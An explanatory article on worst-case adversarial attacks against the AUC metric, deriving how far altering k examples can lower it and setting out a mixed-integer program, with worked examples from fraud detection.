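# Adversarial attacks on AUC: how far altering a limited number of examples can lower a ranking metric

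## What AUC measures and what the attacker may change

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC, measures how well a model's numerical scores separate two classes of examples. A good model gives higher scores to positive examples, such as fraudulent payments or diseased patients, than to negative ones. AUC lies between 0 and 1. A model that ranks every positive above every negative has an AUC of 1, and scores that carry no information about the class give an AUC of about 0.5.

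An adversarial attack changes data to make a model perform badly. When the target is AUC, the attacker tries to push positives below negatives in the ranking while altering only a limited number of examples. How low AUC can go depends partly on how the metric is calculated and partly on what the attacker is allowed to do.

### From scores to the area under the curve

Turning scores into decisions requires a threshold. Examples that score above it are predicted positive, and the rest are predicted negative. The true positive rate is the share of actual positives above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of actual negatives above it. Accuracy is the share of all examples on the correct side of the threshold.

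In a small hypothetical data set of ten examples, the four positives score 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40, and the six negatives score 0.70, 0.50, 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. With a threshold of 0.55, three positives and one negative score above it, so the true positive rate is 3/4 and the false positive rate is 1/6. Accuracy is 8 out of 10, because the positive at 0.40 and the negative at 0.70 are misclassified.

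Both rates depend on the threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots them at every threshold, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. As the threshold falls from above the highest score to below the lowest, each of the n positives it passes raises the curve by 1/n, and each of the m negatives moves the curve right by 1/m. For the ten scores, the curve rises to a height of 1/2 (past 0.90 and 0.80), moves right at 0.70, rises to 3/4 at 0.60, moves right at 0.50, reaches full height at 0.40 and then runs level through the four remaining negatives.

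Each step to the right in this staircase corresponds to one negative and has a column of width 1/m beneath it. The column's height is the share of positives that the threshold has already passed, which is the share that score higher than that negative. In the example, the six columns have heights 1/2, 3/4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 5.25. Multiplying this sum by the width, 1/6, gives an area under the staircase of 0.875.

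Adding up columns is therefore the same as counting pairs. For each pair of one positive i and one negative j, define a pairwise indicator z_ij that is 1 if the positive has the higher score and 0 if it does not. When no scores are equal,

AUC = (1 / nm) × (sum of z_ij over all nm pairs).

The ten scores form 4 × 6 = 24 pairs, and the model orders 21 of them correctly:

| Score of the positive | Negatives below it | Negatives above it |
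|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6 | none |
| 0.80 | 6 | none |
| 0.60 | 5 | 0.70 |
| 0.40 | 4 | 0.70 and 0.50 |

The count in the numerator is the Mann–Whitney U statistic, which is used to test whether values in one group tend to exceed those in another. Dividing U by the number of pairs gives the AUC of the sample, as Grendár (2025) restates in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*. Hanley and McNeil (1982) made the link familiar in medicine with *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. They stressed that the area equals the probability of ranking a random diseased patient above a random healthy one, whatever the shapes of the two score distributions.

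AUC usually counts a tied pair, a positive and a negative with the same score, as one half. This follows from the geometry of the ROC curve. The threshold passes both examples together, so the curve moves diagonally, and the area below the diagonal is half the rectangle. In an example from Hanley and McNeil, one reader rated 109 CT images, 58 normal and 51 abnormal, on a five-point scale, and 310 of the 2,958 pairs were tied. Counting ties as one half gives an AUC of 0.893, exactly the area under the straight-line ROC curve. Counting them as failures gives 0.841. Some papers use this stricter convention. The formula in *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) gives credit only when the positive scores strictly higher, so an attacker who turns a correctly ranked pair into a tie removes all of its credit instead of half.

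AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so many changes that affect accuracy leave it unchanged. Halving all ten scores keeps AUC at 0.875, but no example then exceeds the threshold of 0.55, and accuracy drops to 6 out of 10. Lowering the positive at 0.90 to 0.71 also leaves AUC unchanged, because it still ranks above the same negatives. An attack can lower AUC only by reversing the order of positive-negative pairs, or at least tying them.

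An attacker can push AUC below 0.5 by reversing enough pairs, and AUC reaches 0 if every pair ends up in the wrong order. A value of 0.5 means only that neither group tends to outrank the other. Grendár simulated two groups with the same mean but very different spreads (standard deviations of 0.1 and 3) and found an average AUC of 0.50 over 10,000 runs.

### Why fraud detection reports it

In card fraud detection, for example, positives are rare and AUC is a standard metric. The public IEEE-CIS data set contains 590,540 online transactions, of which 20,663, or 3.5%, are fraudulent. A model that called every transaction legitimate would have an accuracy of 96.5% and catch no fraud, which is why Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, warn against using accuracy on such data. If that model gave every transaction the same score, its AUC would be 0.5, because every pair would be tied.

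*Validation-Stage Combinatorial Fusion Analysis for Imbalanced Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) uses AUC to measure overall ranking on these data and reports, for example, a value of 0.833 for logistic regression. *Performance metrics*, an online chapter on building fraud models, quotes the Fraud Detection Handbook, which calls AUC the field's de facto metric but cautions that it can mislead when positives are very rare.

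Two models can have nearly the same AUC but differ widely in average precision, a ranking metric that gives most weight to the top of the list. In the *Validation-Stage* results, a nearest-neighbour model and a linear discriminant model have AUCs of 0.808 and 0.803, but their average precision is 0.413 and 0.213. An investigator who can check only the highest-scoring transactions would much prefer the first model. Several fraud studies, including that of Zeng and colleagues, therefore report the area under the precision–recall curve, which average precision estimates. Their results cannot be converted to AUC.

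Because fraud is rare, each fraud also appears in many more pairs than each legitimate transaction does. In IEEE-CIS, every fraud forms a pair with each of the 569,877 legitimate transactions, which makes about 11.8 billion pairs in total. Each legitimate transaction is in only 20,663 of them. The number of pairs that include an example limits how far altering it can lower AUC.

### What the attacker alters, and how many examples

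An attack on AUC is well defined only if we specify what the attacker alters, how many examples they may alter, how much each one may change, and what the attacker knows.

Attacks differ mainly in whether they alter the data a model is tested on or the data it learns from. In a test-time attack, the model is fixed and the attacker alters the examples it scores, as when a fraudster pads an account's history with innocent-looking purchases. A poisoning attack alters the training data to make the model itself worse. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, makes the same distinction in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and calls test-time attacks "evasion". The difference is large for AUC. Altering k test examples can affect only the pairs that contain at least one of them, because all other scores stay the same. If the attacker alters k training examples instead, the scores of unaltered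 test examples can also change, so any pair can be affected.

Someone with access to a system's stored outputs could also change the scores directly. This is less common in practice, but it is a convenient way to study test-time attacks, since an altered input affects AUC only through its score. Altering the labels of the evaluation data can change both the ranking and the denominator of AUC, which is the number of positive-negative pairs. If the attacker relabels one of the four positives in the ten-score data as a negative, the number of pairs falls from 24 (4 × 6) to 21 (3 × 7). Relabelling every positive would leave no pairs and make AUC undefined, as *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts* (2015) points out.

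The budget, k, is the largest number of examples the attacker may alter. This limit fits cases where the attacker controls only some of the data, as when a fraud ring controls its own accounts or a dishonest supplier controls its own records. NIST describes a roughly similar case, in which researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples among them.

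### How far each example may move

An attacker's reach is the furthest that one example's score can move, given the limit on how much the example may change. A linear model's score is a weighted sum of the features, so if every feature may change by at most ε, the score can change by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With weights of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the reach is 0.1. There is no such formula for neural networks, so researchers either search for a damaging change, which may move the score by less than the true reach, or calculate an upper bound on the reach. The simplest assumption is free movement, under which an altered example can take any score.

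Letting an attacker change every feature freely often overstates what a real attacker could do. Zeng and colleagues attacked a neural network on the IEEE-CIS fraud data by letting every feature change by up to 0.1 in standardised units, and the area under the precision–recall curve fell from 0.433 to 0.075. When they required the altered records to remain valid and barred changes to fields outside a fraudster's control, such as the platform's internal risk features, the area fell only to 0.412. On a set of consumer loans, however, the same restrictions gave the attacked model no protection, and the area fell from 0.308 to 0.105 with or without them. They attribute this to borrowers being able to change the fields the loan model relies on. Reach therefore depends on both the model and the attacker, and it may differ from one example to the next.

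### A limit on number is not a limit on size

Budget and reach are easy to confuse, partly because much of the literature on adversarial examples uses "perturbation budget" to mean the permitted size of the change to each example. Zeng and colleagues use the phrase this way for their limit of 0.1, and they set no cap on the number of records altered.

A numerical limit on an attack may not limit how many examples the attacker can alter. In *Securing the Deep Fraud Detector in Large-Scale E-Commerce Platform*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2019) attacked the fraud detector of the Chinese marketplace Taobao by adding fake browsing records to the buyer's history. They allowed up to 30 extra records per transaction, and average precision fell from 0.892 to 0.238. But they did not limit the number of transactions altered. The test data held 300,000 transactions, with about one fraud for every 30 benign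 ones, and the attacker could alter all of the nearly 10,000 frauds, so the drop cannot be read as the effect of altering a small number k of examples.

The ten scores show the difference between limiting how many examples an attacker may alter and limiting how far each score may move. An attacker who may move one score by any amount can raise the negative at 0.10 to 0.95, above all four positives. This reverses four pairs and lowers AUC to 17/24, or 0.708. An attacker who may alter all ten examples, but move each score by at most 0.06, can also reverse four pairs by lowering every positive and raising every negative by that amount, so AUC again falls to 0.708. An attacker who may alter only one example, and by at most 0.06, can reverse just one pair, by moving the positive at 0.40 below the negative at 0.35. AUC then falls only to 20/24, or 0.833.

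Robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay reliable when data are bad, has terms for this distinction. *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions* (Pittas and Pensia, 2024) contrasts "global but sparse" corruption, where a small fraction of points may change arbitrarily, with "dense but local" corruption, where every point may shift but the average shift is bounded. It also studies the two combined. The same classification applies to attacks on AUC, although the paper's guarantees do not, because they cover estimating means and distributions.

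The bound on the average shift limits neither the number of altered examples nor how far any one of them moves, so an attacker can use the whole allowance on a few. If one example in a hundred is positive, moving every positive by a full unit raises the average shift by only 0.01 units. *DRAUC* (2023), which proposes a way to train models for AUC under this type of attack, observes that in a simplified setting where each class is gathered at a single point, the attacker can ruin AUC with a small average shift by moving mainly the rare class.

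### What the attacker knows

NIST distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about the model and its training data, from black-box attackers, who can at most submit queries and see the answers, with gray-box cases in between. Attacks on AUC also call for knowledge of other examples' scores. A fraudster can try to lower a transaction's score without knowing any others, but whether this reverses any pairs depends on the scores of the legitimate transactions. To choose the most damaging k examples from a data set, an attacker needs the scores and labels of all the examples in it.

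Worst-case analysis assumes a fully informed attacker because a bound that holds against one also holds against a less informed attacker with the same budget and reach. The bound may be very pessimistic, however. The people behind the 100 phishing pages cropped, masked and blurred images, without using any optimisation.

The evidence on attackers who can alter at most k examples comes from worst-case theory, exact optimisation and computational studies with solvers. Experiments on neural networks mostly limit how much each example can change, rather than how many examples can change. A separate body of work studies attacks on the training data.

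## How far k altered examples can move AUC

When an altered example can take any score (free movement), counting positive-negative pairs shows how far an attacker can lower AUC. The maximum drop depends mainly on the size of the smaller class, and a short search finds the exact worst case for any set of scores.

### One altered example

AUC averages the pairwise indicators over nm pairs, so each pair contributes at most 1/(nm). A positive is in m pairs, one with each negative, so changing its score lowers AUC by at most m/(nm) = 1/n, which happens if all m pairs go from right to wrong. A negative is in n pairs, so changing its score lowers AUC by at most n/(nm) = 1/m. Changing one example's score therefore lowers AUC by at most 1/min(n, m), where min(n, m) is the size of the smaller class. The same limit applies to increases.

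In the ten-score data, with four positives and six negatives, altering one positive can lower AUC by at most 1/4, and altering one negative can lower it by at most 1/6. The positive at 0.90 outranks all six negatives, so dropping its score below 0.10 reverses six pairs and lowers AUC from 21/24 to 15/24, a fall of 1/4. The positive at 0.40 outranks only four negatives, so altering it can lower AUC by at most 4/24. Altering an example can lower AUC by the full limit only if all its pairs start in the right order.

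*A Large Deviation Bound for the Area Under the ROC Curve*, by Agarwal, Graepel and colleagues, proves these limits with ties counted as one half. Ties don't change the limits because each pair still contributes between 0 and 1. The proof reappears in *Generalization Bounds for the Area Under the ROC Curve* (2005). Both papers are about how far the AUC measured on a random test sample can stray from the model's true ranking accuracy, not about attacks. They use McDiarmid's inequality, which converts a cap on each example's influence into a cap on the probability of a large error. For 50 positives and 950 negatives, their formula puts the measured AUC within about 0.197 of the true value with 95% confidence. This margin is conservative because it has to hold for every possible distribution of scores.

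McDiarmid's inequality relies on random errors in different examples partly cancelling. An attacker's changes all move AUC in the same direction, so bounding their total effect requires adding up the one-example limits.

### When the label changes too

Boyd (2014), in *Mitigating the Risks of Thresholdless Metrics in Machine Learning Evaluation*, needed a limit that also covers changes of label. The limit was for differential privacy, which guarantees that a published statistic reveals very little about any one person's record. One way to provide this guarantee is to add random noise scaled to the statistic's local sensitivity, which is the largest change that altering one example can cause, for data with given class sizes.

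Label changes complicate the count because they alter the number of pairs. Suppose a negative becomes a positive, so that nm pairs become (n + 1)(m − 1). Let C be the number of correctly ordered pairs that do not contain this example. Let T be the number of correct pairs it belongs to as a negative, and T′ the number it belongs to as a positive. Then

AUC before = (C + T) / nm

AUC after = (C + T′) / ((n + 1)(m − 1)).

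The second denominator exceeds the first by m − n − 1. If negatives outnumber positives (m > n), this difference is at least zero, so each C pair adds no more to AUC after the change than before. The fall is then largest when C and T are as large as possible and T′ is zero. This happens when the ranking was perfect and the relabelled example sits at the bottom. AUC drops from 1 to n/(n + 1), a fall of 1/(n + 1), which is rounded up to 1/n in Boyd's proof.

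If there are at least as many positives as negatives, the C pairs have more weight after the change, so the largest fall is n/nm = 1/m, when C is zero. The same argument with the classes swapped covers turning a positive into a negative. Together with the two cases in which only the score changes, this gives Boyd's Theorem 5.1, which states that the local sensitivity of AUC is 1/min(n, m) whenever each class has more than one example. If a class has a single example, relabelling it would leave no pairs, and Boyd sets the sensitivity to 1, the full range of AUC. The proof assumes that no scores are tied. *Differential privacy for classifier evaluation* (Boyd, Lantz and Page, 2015) later presented mechanisms for releasing AUC privately.

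In the ten-score data, relabelling an example lowers AUC less than moving a score. If the attacker relabels the negative at 0.10 as a positive, 17 of 25 pairs are in order and AUC is 0.68. Relabelling the positive at 0.90 as a negative leaves 15 of 21 pairs in order, for an AUC of 0.714. Moving the positive at 0.90 to the bottom lowers AUC to 0.625.

The limit on how far each label change can move AUC grows slightly as positives are relabelled, because fewer positives remain. With 50 positives and 950 negatives, the limits for five relabelled positives are 1/50, 1/49, 1/48, 1/47 and 1/46, which add up to 0.104. If labels stay fixed, the limit remains 1/50 for each altered positive, and five add up to 0.100. The rest of this section keeps labels fixed.

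### Several changes to a perfect ranking

An attacker who alters a of the n positives and b of the m negatives can lower AUC by at most a/n + b/m, the sum of the one-example limits. If the attacker can alter k examples in total, AUC can therefore fall by at most k/min(n, m).

For a model that ranks every positive above every negative, the exact result is also easy to find. The attacker moves the a positives below everything else and the b negatives above everything else. Every pair that contains an altered example is now in the wrong order. The pairs between the n − a untouched positives and the m − b untouched negatives are still in the right order, and no choice of new scores could change that. The lowest possible AUC is therefore

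(n − a)(m − b) / nm = (1 − a/n)(1 − b/m).

This expands to 1 − a/n − b/m + ab/nm. The last term corrects for double counting. A pair of one altered positive and one altered negative is counted in both a/n and b/m, but the attacker can reverse it only once. An attacker who alters examples from both classes therefore wastes some of the budget.

The best split follows from the product (n − a)(m − b). Since a + b = k, the two factors always add up to n + m − k, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is smallest when the numbers are as unequal as possible. The attacker should therefore take every example from one class. Taking k positives leaves (n − k)m correct pairs, and taking k negatives leaves n(m − k). The first number is smaller if positives are the smaller class. For any budget up to min(n, m), the lowest AUC is

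1 − k/min(n, m),

and an attacker who can alter the whole of the smaller class can bring AUC to zero.

The choice of class matters a great deal when one class is rare. With 50 positives, 950 negatives and a budget of five, the possible splits give:

| Positives altered | Negatives altered | Lowest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.900 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.919 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.938 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.957 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.976 |
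| 0 | 5 | 0.995 |

Five positives appear in 4,750 of the 47,500 positive-negative pairs, while five negatives appear in only 250. The attacker would have to alter 95 negatives to bring AUC down to 0.90 without altering any positives.

To reduce a perfect AUC to 0.5, an attacker must alter half of the smaller class, rounded up. That is 25 of the 1,000 examples here. In the IEEE-CIS fraud data, it is 10,332 frauds, or 1.75% of all transactions. If the classes were equal in size, the attacker would have to alter a quarter of all the data. An attacker who had to alter the same share of each class would need to alter about 29% of both, because (1 − 0.293)² is roughly 0.5.

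### The exact worst case for any ranking

Real models already rank some pairs in the wrong order, and an attacker gains nothing from those pairs, so which examples to alter depends on the scores. Almost all possible sets of examples can be ruled out in advance. Searching every set would be hopeless even for a modest dataset, since there are more than eight trillion ways to choose five examples out of 1,000.

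An attacker who alters *a* positives and *b* negatives can do no better than to choose the *a* highest-scoring positives and the *b* lowest-scoring negatives. Suppose the negatives are already chosen. The altered positives go to the bottom of the ranking, where they outrank nothing, so the remaining AUC comes from pairs in which an untouched positive outranks an untouched negative. Whichever negatives were chosen, a higher-scoring positive outranks at least as many of the untouched ones as a lower-scoring positive does. If the attacker's list includes a low positive and omits a higher one, swapping the two therefore lowers AUC or leaves it unchanged. Repeating the swap leads to the *a* highest-scoring positives. The same argument with the roles of positives and negatives reversed gives the *b* lowest-scoring negatives.

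The attacker now only has to decide how to split the budget between the classes. Altering another example in this way never raises AUC, so the attacker can use the whole budget. A budget of k allows k + 1 splits, from all positives to all negatives (fewer if k exceeds the size of a class). After sorting the scores once, the attacker can count the surviving correct pairs for each split in a single pass through the data. The smallest count gives the exact minimum AUC without integer programming.

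For the ten scores and budgets of one and two, the splits are:

| Budget | Altered positives | Altered negatives | Pairs still in order | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | none | 15 of 24 | 0.625 |
| 1 | none | 0.10 | 17 of 24 | 0.708 |
| 2 | 0.90 and 0.80 | none | 9 of 24 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 12 of 24 | 0.500 |
| 2 | none | 0.10 and 0.20 | 13 of 24 | 0.542 |

Altering two of the ten scores can push AUC well below 0.5. With one or two alterations, the largest fall in AUC equals the simple limit of k/4, because the top two positives outrank every negative. With three, the best attack also alters the positive scored 0.60, which already ranks below one negative. AUC therefore falls to 4/24, or 0.167, rather than the 0.125 that the simple limit would allow.

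An attacker who skips the search and always attacks the smaller class, or who alters the most damaging example at each step, can miss the best attack. Suppose nine examples are ranked, from the top, as three positives, three negatives, two positives and one negative. Of the 20 positive-negative pairs, 14 are in order. With a budget of one, the best target is the bottom negative, which reverses five pairs. With a budget of three, the best attack alters only the three top positives, even though positives are the larger class. This leaves two correct pairs and an AUC of 0.10. Starting with the bottom negative and then choosing the most damaging example at each step would leave three correct pairs and an AUC of 0.15.

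When positives are very rare, the best single example to alter is unlikely to be a negative. With 50 positives and 950 negatives, altering a negative can reverse at most 50 pairs. A negative would be the best target only if the highest-scoring positive outranked fewer than 50 negatives. More than 900 negatives would then have to score at least as high as the best positive, which would happen only with a very poor model.

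The swapping argument assumes that an altered example can be given any score. If alterations can change scores only by a limited amount, a high-scoring positive may be unable to drop below even one negative, and the best choice of examples to alter then depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order.

### The same limits in missing data

Statisticians derived the same numbers while working on a different problem. In *On two-sample testing for data with arbitrarily missing values*, Zeng, Adams and Bodenham (2024) study the Mann–Whitney test when some observations are missing and could have had any value. This happens in clinical trials when patients drop out, possibly because the treatment is failing them. Some trial analysts have given dropouts the worst possible rank. Zeng, Adams and Bodenham instead compute the full range of values the statistic could take, and declare a result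 significant only if it would be significant everywhere in that range.

Suppose n′ of the n values in one group and m′ of the m values in the other are observed, and let U′ be the Mann–Whitney count for the observed values alone. With no ties and no limit on the missing values, their Theorem 3.3 says that the complete count U satisfies

U′ ≤ U ≤ U′ + (nm − n′m′).

At the lower end, every missing value in the first group lies below everything else and every missing value in the second group lies above, which is where an attacker would place them. If the observed values are perfectly separated, U′ = n′m′, so the AUC is n′m′/(nm). With a missing positives and b missing negatives, this equals (1 − a/n)(1 − b/m), the formula for the attacked AUC.

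When values are missing, the analyst knows which ones and computes one range for the AUC. An attacker instead picks the k examples that make the lower end of the range as low as possible, and the analyst may not know which ones they are. The theorem gives the minimum AUC for a given choice of examples, and the search over splits finds the worst choice.

The test also shows that an attacker can remove the evidence that a model ranks better than chance before AUC falls to 0.5. With two groups of 100, AUC must exceed about 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level. If 20% of each group is missing and the observed values separate perfectly, the full data could have an AUC as low as 0.64, so a significant result is still possible. If 20% of one group and 30% of the other are missing, the minimum is 0.56, and no observed data could be significant. With 30% missing from each, it is 0.49, and Zeng,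 Adams and Bodenham prove that their method can then never reach significance, however large the samples. For 50 positives and 950 negatives, their formula gives a threshold of about 0.582. An attacker can push a perfect model below that by altering 21 positives, four fewer than it takes to reach 0.5.

A model with a lower AUC can tolerate fewer missing or altered examples. In one simulation with 100 values per group, the two groups follow normal distributions one standard deviation apart, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.76. The method's power to detect the difference drops sharply once more than 10% of the data is missing, because the guaranteed AUC falls from about 0.81 × 0.76 = 0.62 with 10% missing from each group, which is still significant, to about 0.64 × 0.76 = 0.49 with 20% missing. When the groups are three standard deviations apart, the method can still work with more than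 20% missing.

Scores confined to a fixed range, such as probabilities between 0 and 1, can make the attack slightly weaker. If some unaltered negatives already score exactly 0, an altered positive can only tie with them, and AUC counts each tie as half a correctly ranked pair.

### A bound from shifts in the score distributions

A third derivation uses each class's distribution of scores instead of individual examples. Suppose that, at every threshold, the share of positives scoring above it changes by at most η, and so does the share of negatives. AUC is the average, over the negatives, of the share of positives that score higher. Changing the positives' distribution changes this share by at most η for each negative, so the average also changes by at most η. AUC is also the average, over the positives, of the share of negatives that score lower, so changing the negatives' distribution adds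 at most another η, for a total change of at most 2η.

*ScoreShield* (Razeghi and Rahimi, 2026) proves a bound of this form for systems, such as face recognition, that add random noise to similarity scores to protect privacy. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the score density never exceeds L, then η is at most Lσ√(2/π). With L = 2 and σ = 0.05, η is at most about 0.08 and AUC changes by at most 0.16. The theorem covers only this kind of noise, but the two-step argument above holds whatever causes the shift, so it also applies to an attacker.

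Altering a of the n positives changes the share of positives above any threshold by at most a/n, however far the altered scores move. Altering b of the m negatives changes their share by at most b/m. AUC can therefore change by at most a/n + b/m, which is also the sum of the one-example limits. For five of 50 positives, the limit is 0.10, and a perfect ranking can fall by exactly that much. Using the larger of the two shifts, η, for both classes would give a limit of 2η = 0.20, twice the true figure.

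The distribution bound also covers attacks that move every score a little, but it can be very loose for them. If an attacker can move each of the ten scores by up to 0.06, the share of positives above some threshold can change by 1/4 and the share of negatives by 1/3. The bound then allows AUC to fall by 14/24, although the attacker can reverse only four of the 24 pairs.

### Whether a real attacker can get there

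If an attacker could move the scores of the altered examples anywhere, the lowest AUC they could reach is a lower bound for any attacker who alters the same number of examples. A real attacker may not be able to reach it. Lowering AUC from 0.875 to 0.625 with one change requires moving a score from 0.90 to below 0.10. In a fraud detector, the attacker would have to make the transaction with the highest fraud score look like one of the safest.

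When an attacker can shift scores only by a limited amount, the gaps between scores limit how far AUC can fall. By a lemma in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026), which compares two scores for the same language-model output, a pair's order can change only if the gap between its scores is no larger than the two shifts combined. The change in AUC is therefore at most the share of pairs with gaps that small. If the attacker can move one of the ten scores by at most 0.25, lowering the positive at 0.90 reverses only one pair. The best target is the positive at 0.40, which can drop below three negatives and bring AUC to 18/24, or 0.75. If scores could move freely, lowering that positive would do the least damage.

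For a good model, access to the rare class, here the positives, matters far more than knowing exactly which positives to alter. If an attacker picks k of the n positives at random and moves them to the bottom of the ranking, AUC falls on average to its original value times (1 − k/n). With an AUC of 0.95 and 50 positives, moving five random positives lowers AUC to 0.855 on average, and the best choice of five could not lower it below 0.85. An attacker who controls five records drawn at random from all 1,000 will mostly hold negatives, and would lower a perfect AUC by only about 0.01 on average, even if they could move those records anywhere in the ranking.

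Fraud is hard to defend against in this respect because fraudsters control the rare class and already want its scores to be low. They are limited in how much they can alter, but in the *FraudBench* experiments, realistic restrictions protected the card-payment model and not the loan model.

Changes that aren't optimised usually move a metric much less than a worst-case bound allows. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, examines a bound on how much accuracy can change when the data shift by a given amount. The bound is rarely tight on benchmark data, because real shifts seldom line up with the regions where the classifier makes mistakes, and two shifts of the same size can move accuracy in opposite directions. AUC can also move in either direction. Raising the positive at 0.40 to 0.95 is also a single change, and it lifts AUC from 21/24 to 23/24. This gives some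 reassurance about ordinary drift in the data, but much less about an attacker, who will look for changes that line up with the classifier's mistakes.

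## The attack as a mixed-integer program

When an attacker can move scores only a limited distance, altering the highest-scoring positives and lowest-scoring negatives may not lower AUC the most. The limit also means some pairs change order only if the attacker alters both examples, so the damage from altering one example depends on which others the attacker alters.

A mixed-integer program can still find the worst case. This is an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers and the others may be fractions. Here the whole-number variables record whether to alter each example. General-purpose software, such as the commercial solver Gurobi, searches for the most damaging combination of alterations.

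Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) set out a complete mixed-integer program for this attack in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*. Their model predicted a property of molecules from 1,024 yes-or-no features, each marking whether a chemical substructure was present. The attacker could alter only a limited share of the test molecules, and could flip up to a fixed number of features in each.

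### Each altered example goes to the end of its reach

An attacker has to decide which examples to alter and how to change each one. The best change to an example does not depend on the rest of the attack, so the attacker can work out the best change for each example before choosing which ones to alter.

If all other scores are fixed, lowering a positive's score can turn a correctly ordered pair into a tie or a wrongly ordered pair, but it can never improve a pair's ordering. The lowest score the attacker can give an altered positive is therefore at least as damaging as any other, whatever the other examples' scores are. For the same reason, the attacker should raise an altered negative's score as high as possible. Lee and colleagues use this fact to compute the worst score for every molecule before they choose which molecules to alter.

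Each example then has only two possible scores. Positive i scores s_i if the attacker leaves it alone and s_i − r_i if the attacker alters it, where r_i is its downward reach. Negative j scores t_j if left alone and t_j + r_j if altered, where r_j is its upward reach. The program therefore needs no variables for the changes to the inputs.

Such variables are necessary in a related attack, described in *Ensemble Methods for Robust Support Vector Machines using Integer Programming* (Kurtz, 2022), on a single data point that several linear classifiers vote on. One change has to make as many classifiers as possible misclassify the point, but a change that works against one classifier may move the point to the correct side of another. The program therefore has to search over the change itself, with one continuous variable for each feature. In the attack on AUC, each example has its own change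 and a single score, so this conflict does not arise.

The shortcut would fail if anything other than the limit on the number of altered examples linked the changes. With a fixed total amount of movement to divide among the examples, an attacker would not want to push a positive further than necessary. If the attacker had to add the same change to every altered input of a linear model, all the altered scores would move by the same amount, and pairs of altered examples would keep their order.

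### The program line by line

The program has a variable for each example and a variable for each positive-negative pair. For an example, z_i or z_j is 1 if the attacker alters it and 0 if not. For a pair, p_ij is the pairwise indicator after the attack: 1 if positive i still outranks negative j, and 0 if it does not. The program is:

minimise the sum of p_ij over all nm pairs

subject to

(s_i − r_i z_i) − (t_j + r_j z_j) ≤ M_ij p_ij, for every pair

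sum of all z_i and z_j ≤ k

every z_i, z_j and p_ij is 0 or 1.

The first line counts the pairs still ranked correctly after the attack. AUC is this count divided by nm, which is fixed when labels don't change, so minimising the count also minimises AUC.

The second line is a big-M constraint, which a 0/1 variable switches on or off using a large constant M. Its left side is the gap between the two scores after the attack. If the gap is positive, setting p_ij to 0 would make the right side 0 and violate the constraint. So p_ij must be 1, and the pair counts as surviving. If the gap is zero or negative, either value satisfies the constraint, and minimising the objective sets p_ij to 0 without a further constraint.

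Kurtz uses the same construction for the voting classifiers. Each classifier has a 0/1 variable that must be 1 if the attacked point stays on the correct side, and minimizing the sum of these variables gives the number of classifiers the attack fails to fool.

The third line is the budget, which limits how many examples the attacker may alter, in any mix of the two classes. The last line requires every variable to be 0 or 1, so an example cannot be partly altered and a pair cannot partly survive. With 50 positives and 950 negatives, the program has 1,000 variables for examples and 47,500 for pairs.

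Lee and colleagues write the objective differently. For each pair, they add up four terms:

(1 − z_i)(1 − z_j) × credit if neither moves

\+ z_i (1 − z_j) × credit if only the positive moves

\+ (1 − z_i) z_j × credit if only the negative moves

\+ z_i z_j × credit if both move.

The credit is 1 if the positive ranks above the negative, one half if they tie, and 0 if the positive ranks below. Exactly one of the four products equals 1, so the sum equals the correct credit. This version needs no M or pair variables, but its objective is quadratic because it multiplies variables together. The big-M version is linear and has the same minimum, apart from the treatment of ties.

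### Choosing M

When p_ij is 1, the constraint should rule nothing out, so M_ij must be at least the largest possible value of the left side. Alterations only shrink the gap, so the left side is largest when the attacker alters neither example. The smallest safe value of M_ij is therefore the original gap, s_i − t_j. If that gap is zero or negative, the pair is already lost and can be dropped from the program.

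An M that is too small gives wrong answers. In the ten-score data, the positive at 0.90 and the negative at 0.10 are 0.80 apart. If M were 0.5 and the attacker left both examples alone, the constraint would fail even with p_ij = 1, so the program would wrongly rule out that choice.

An M that is too large leaves the program correct but makes it harder to solve. Solvers usually begin with a relaxation, an easier version of the problem in which the 0/1 variables may take any value between 0 and 1. If M is 1 for every pair, a pair with a gap of 0.05 needs a p_ij of only 0.05 to satisfy its constraint. Across the ten-score data, the p_ij values then add up to 8.1 even if the attacker does nothing, so the relaxation gives an AUC of 0.34 when the true value is 0.875. Setting each M_ij to the pair's own gap removes this error, because p_ij must then be at least 1 when no scores are altered.

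Very large values of M can also cause numerical problems. Solvers accept a variable as an integer if it is within a small tolerance of one. If M is one million, a solver might accept a p_ij of 0.000001 as zero, even though it would allow a gap of 1 to remain.

Kurtz has to derive M from the size of the classifier's weights, the size of the data point and the largest allowed change, because the final scores aren't known in advance. He notes that big-M constraints are computationally challenging. In the attack on AUC, the two possible scores of each example are known, so M can be chosen exactly and later removed.

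### How the program treats ties

If an altered positive gets the same score as a negative, the program sets p_ij to 0, so a tie counts as a lost pair. *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* (Shiina, Ikeda and Takano, 2026) also gives ties no credit, while *A Distributionally Robust Area Under Curve Maximization Model* (Ma and Lejeune, 2020) gives them full credit. Lee and colleagues give the usual half credit.

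How ties are counted can change the resulting AUC. With a reach of 0.10 and a budget of one, the best attack on the ten scores lowers the positive at 0.40 to 0.30, which puts it below the negative at 0.35 and ties it with the negative at 0.30. AUC is then 0.792 if the tie counts as lost, 0.813 if it counts as half and 0.833 if it counts as correct.

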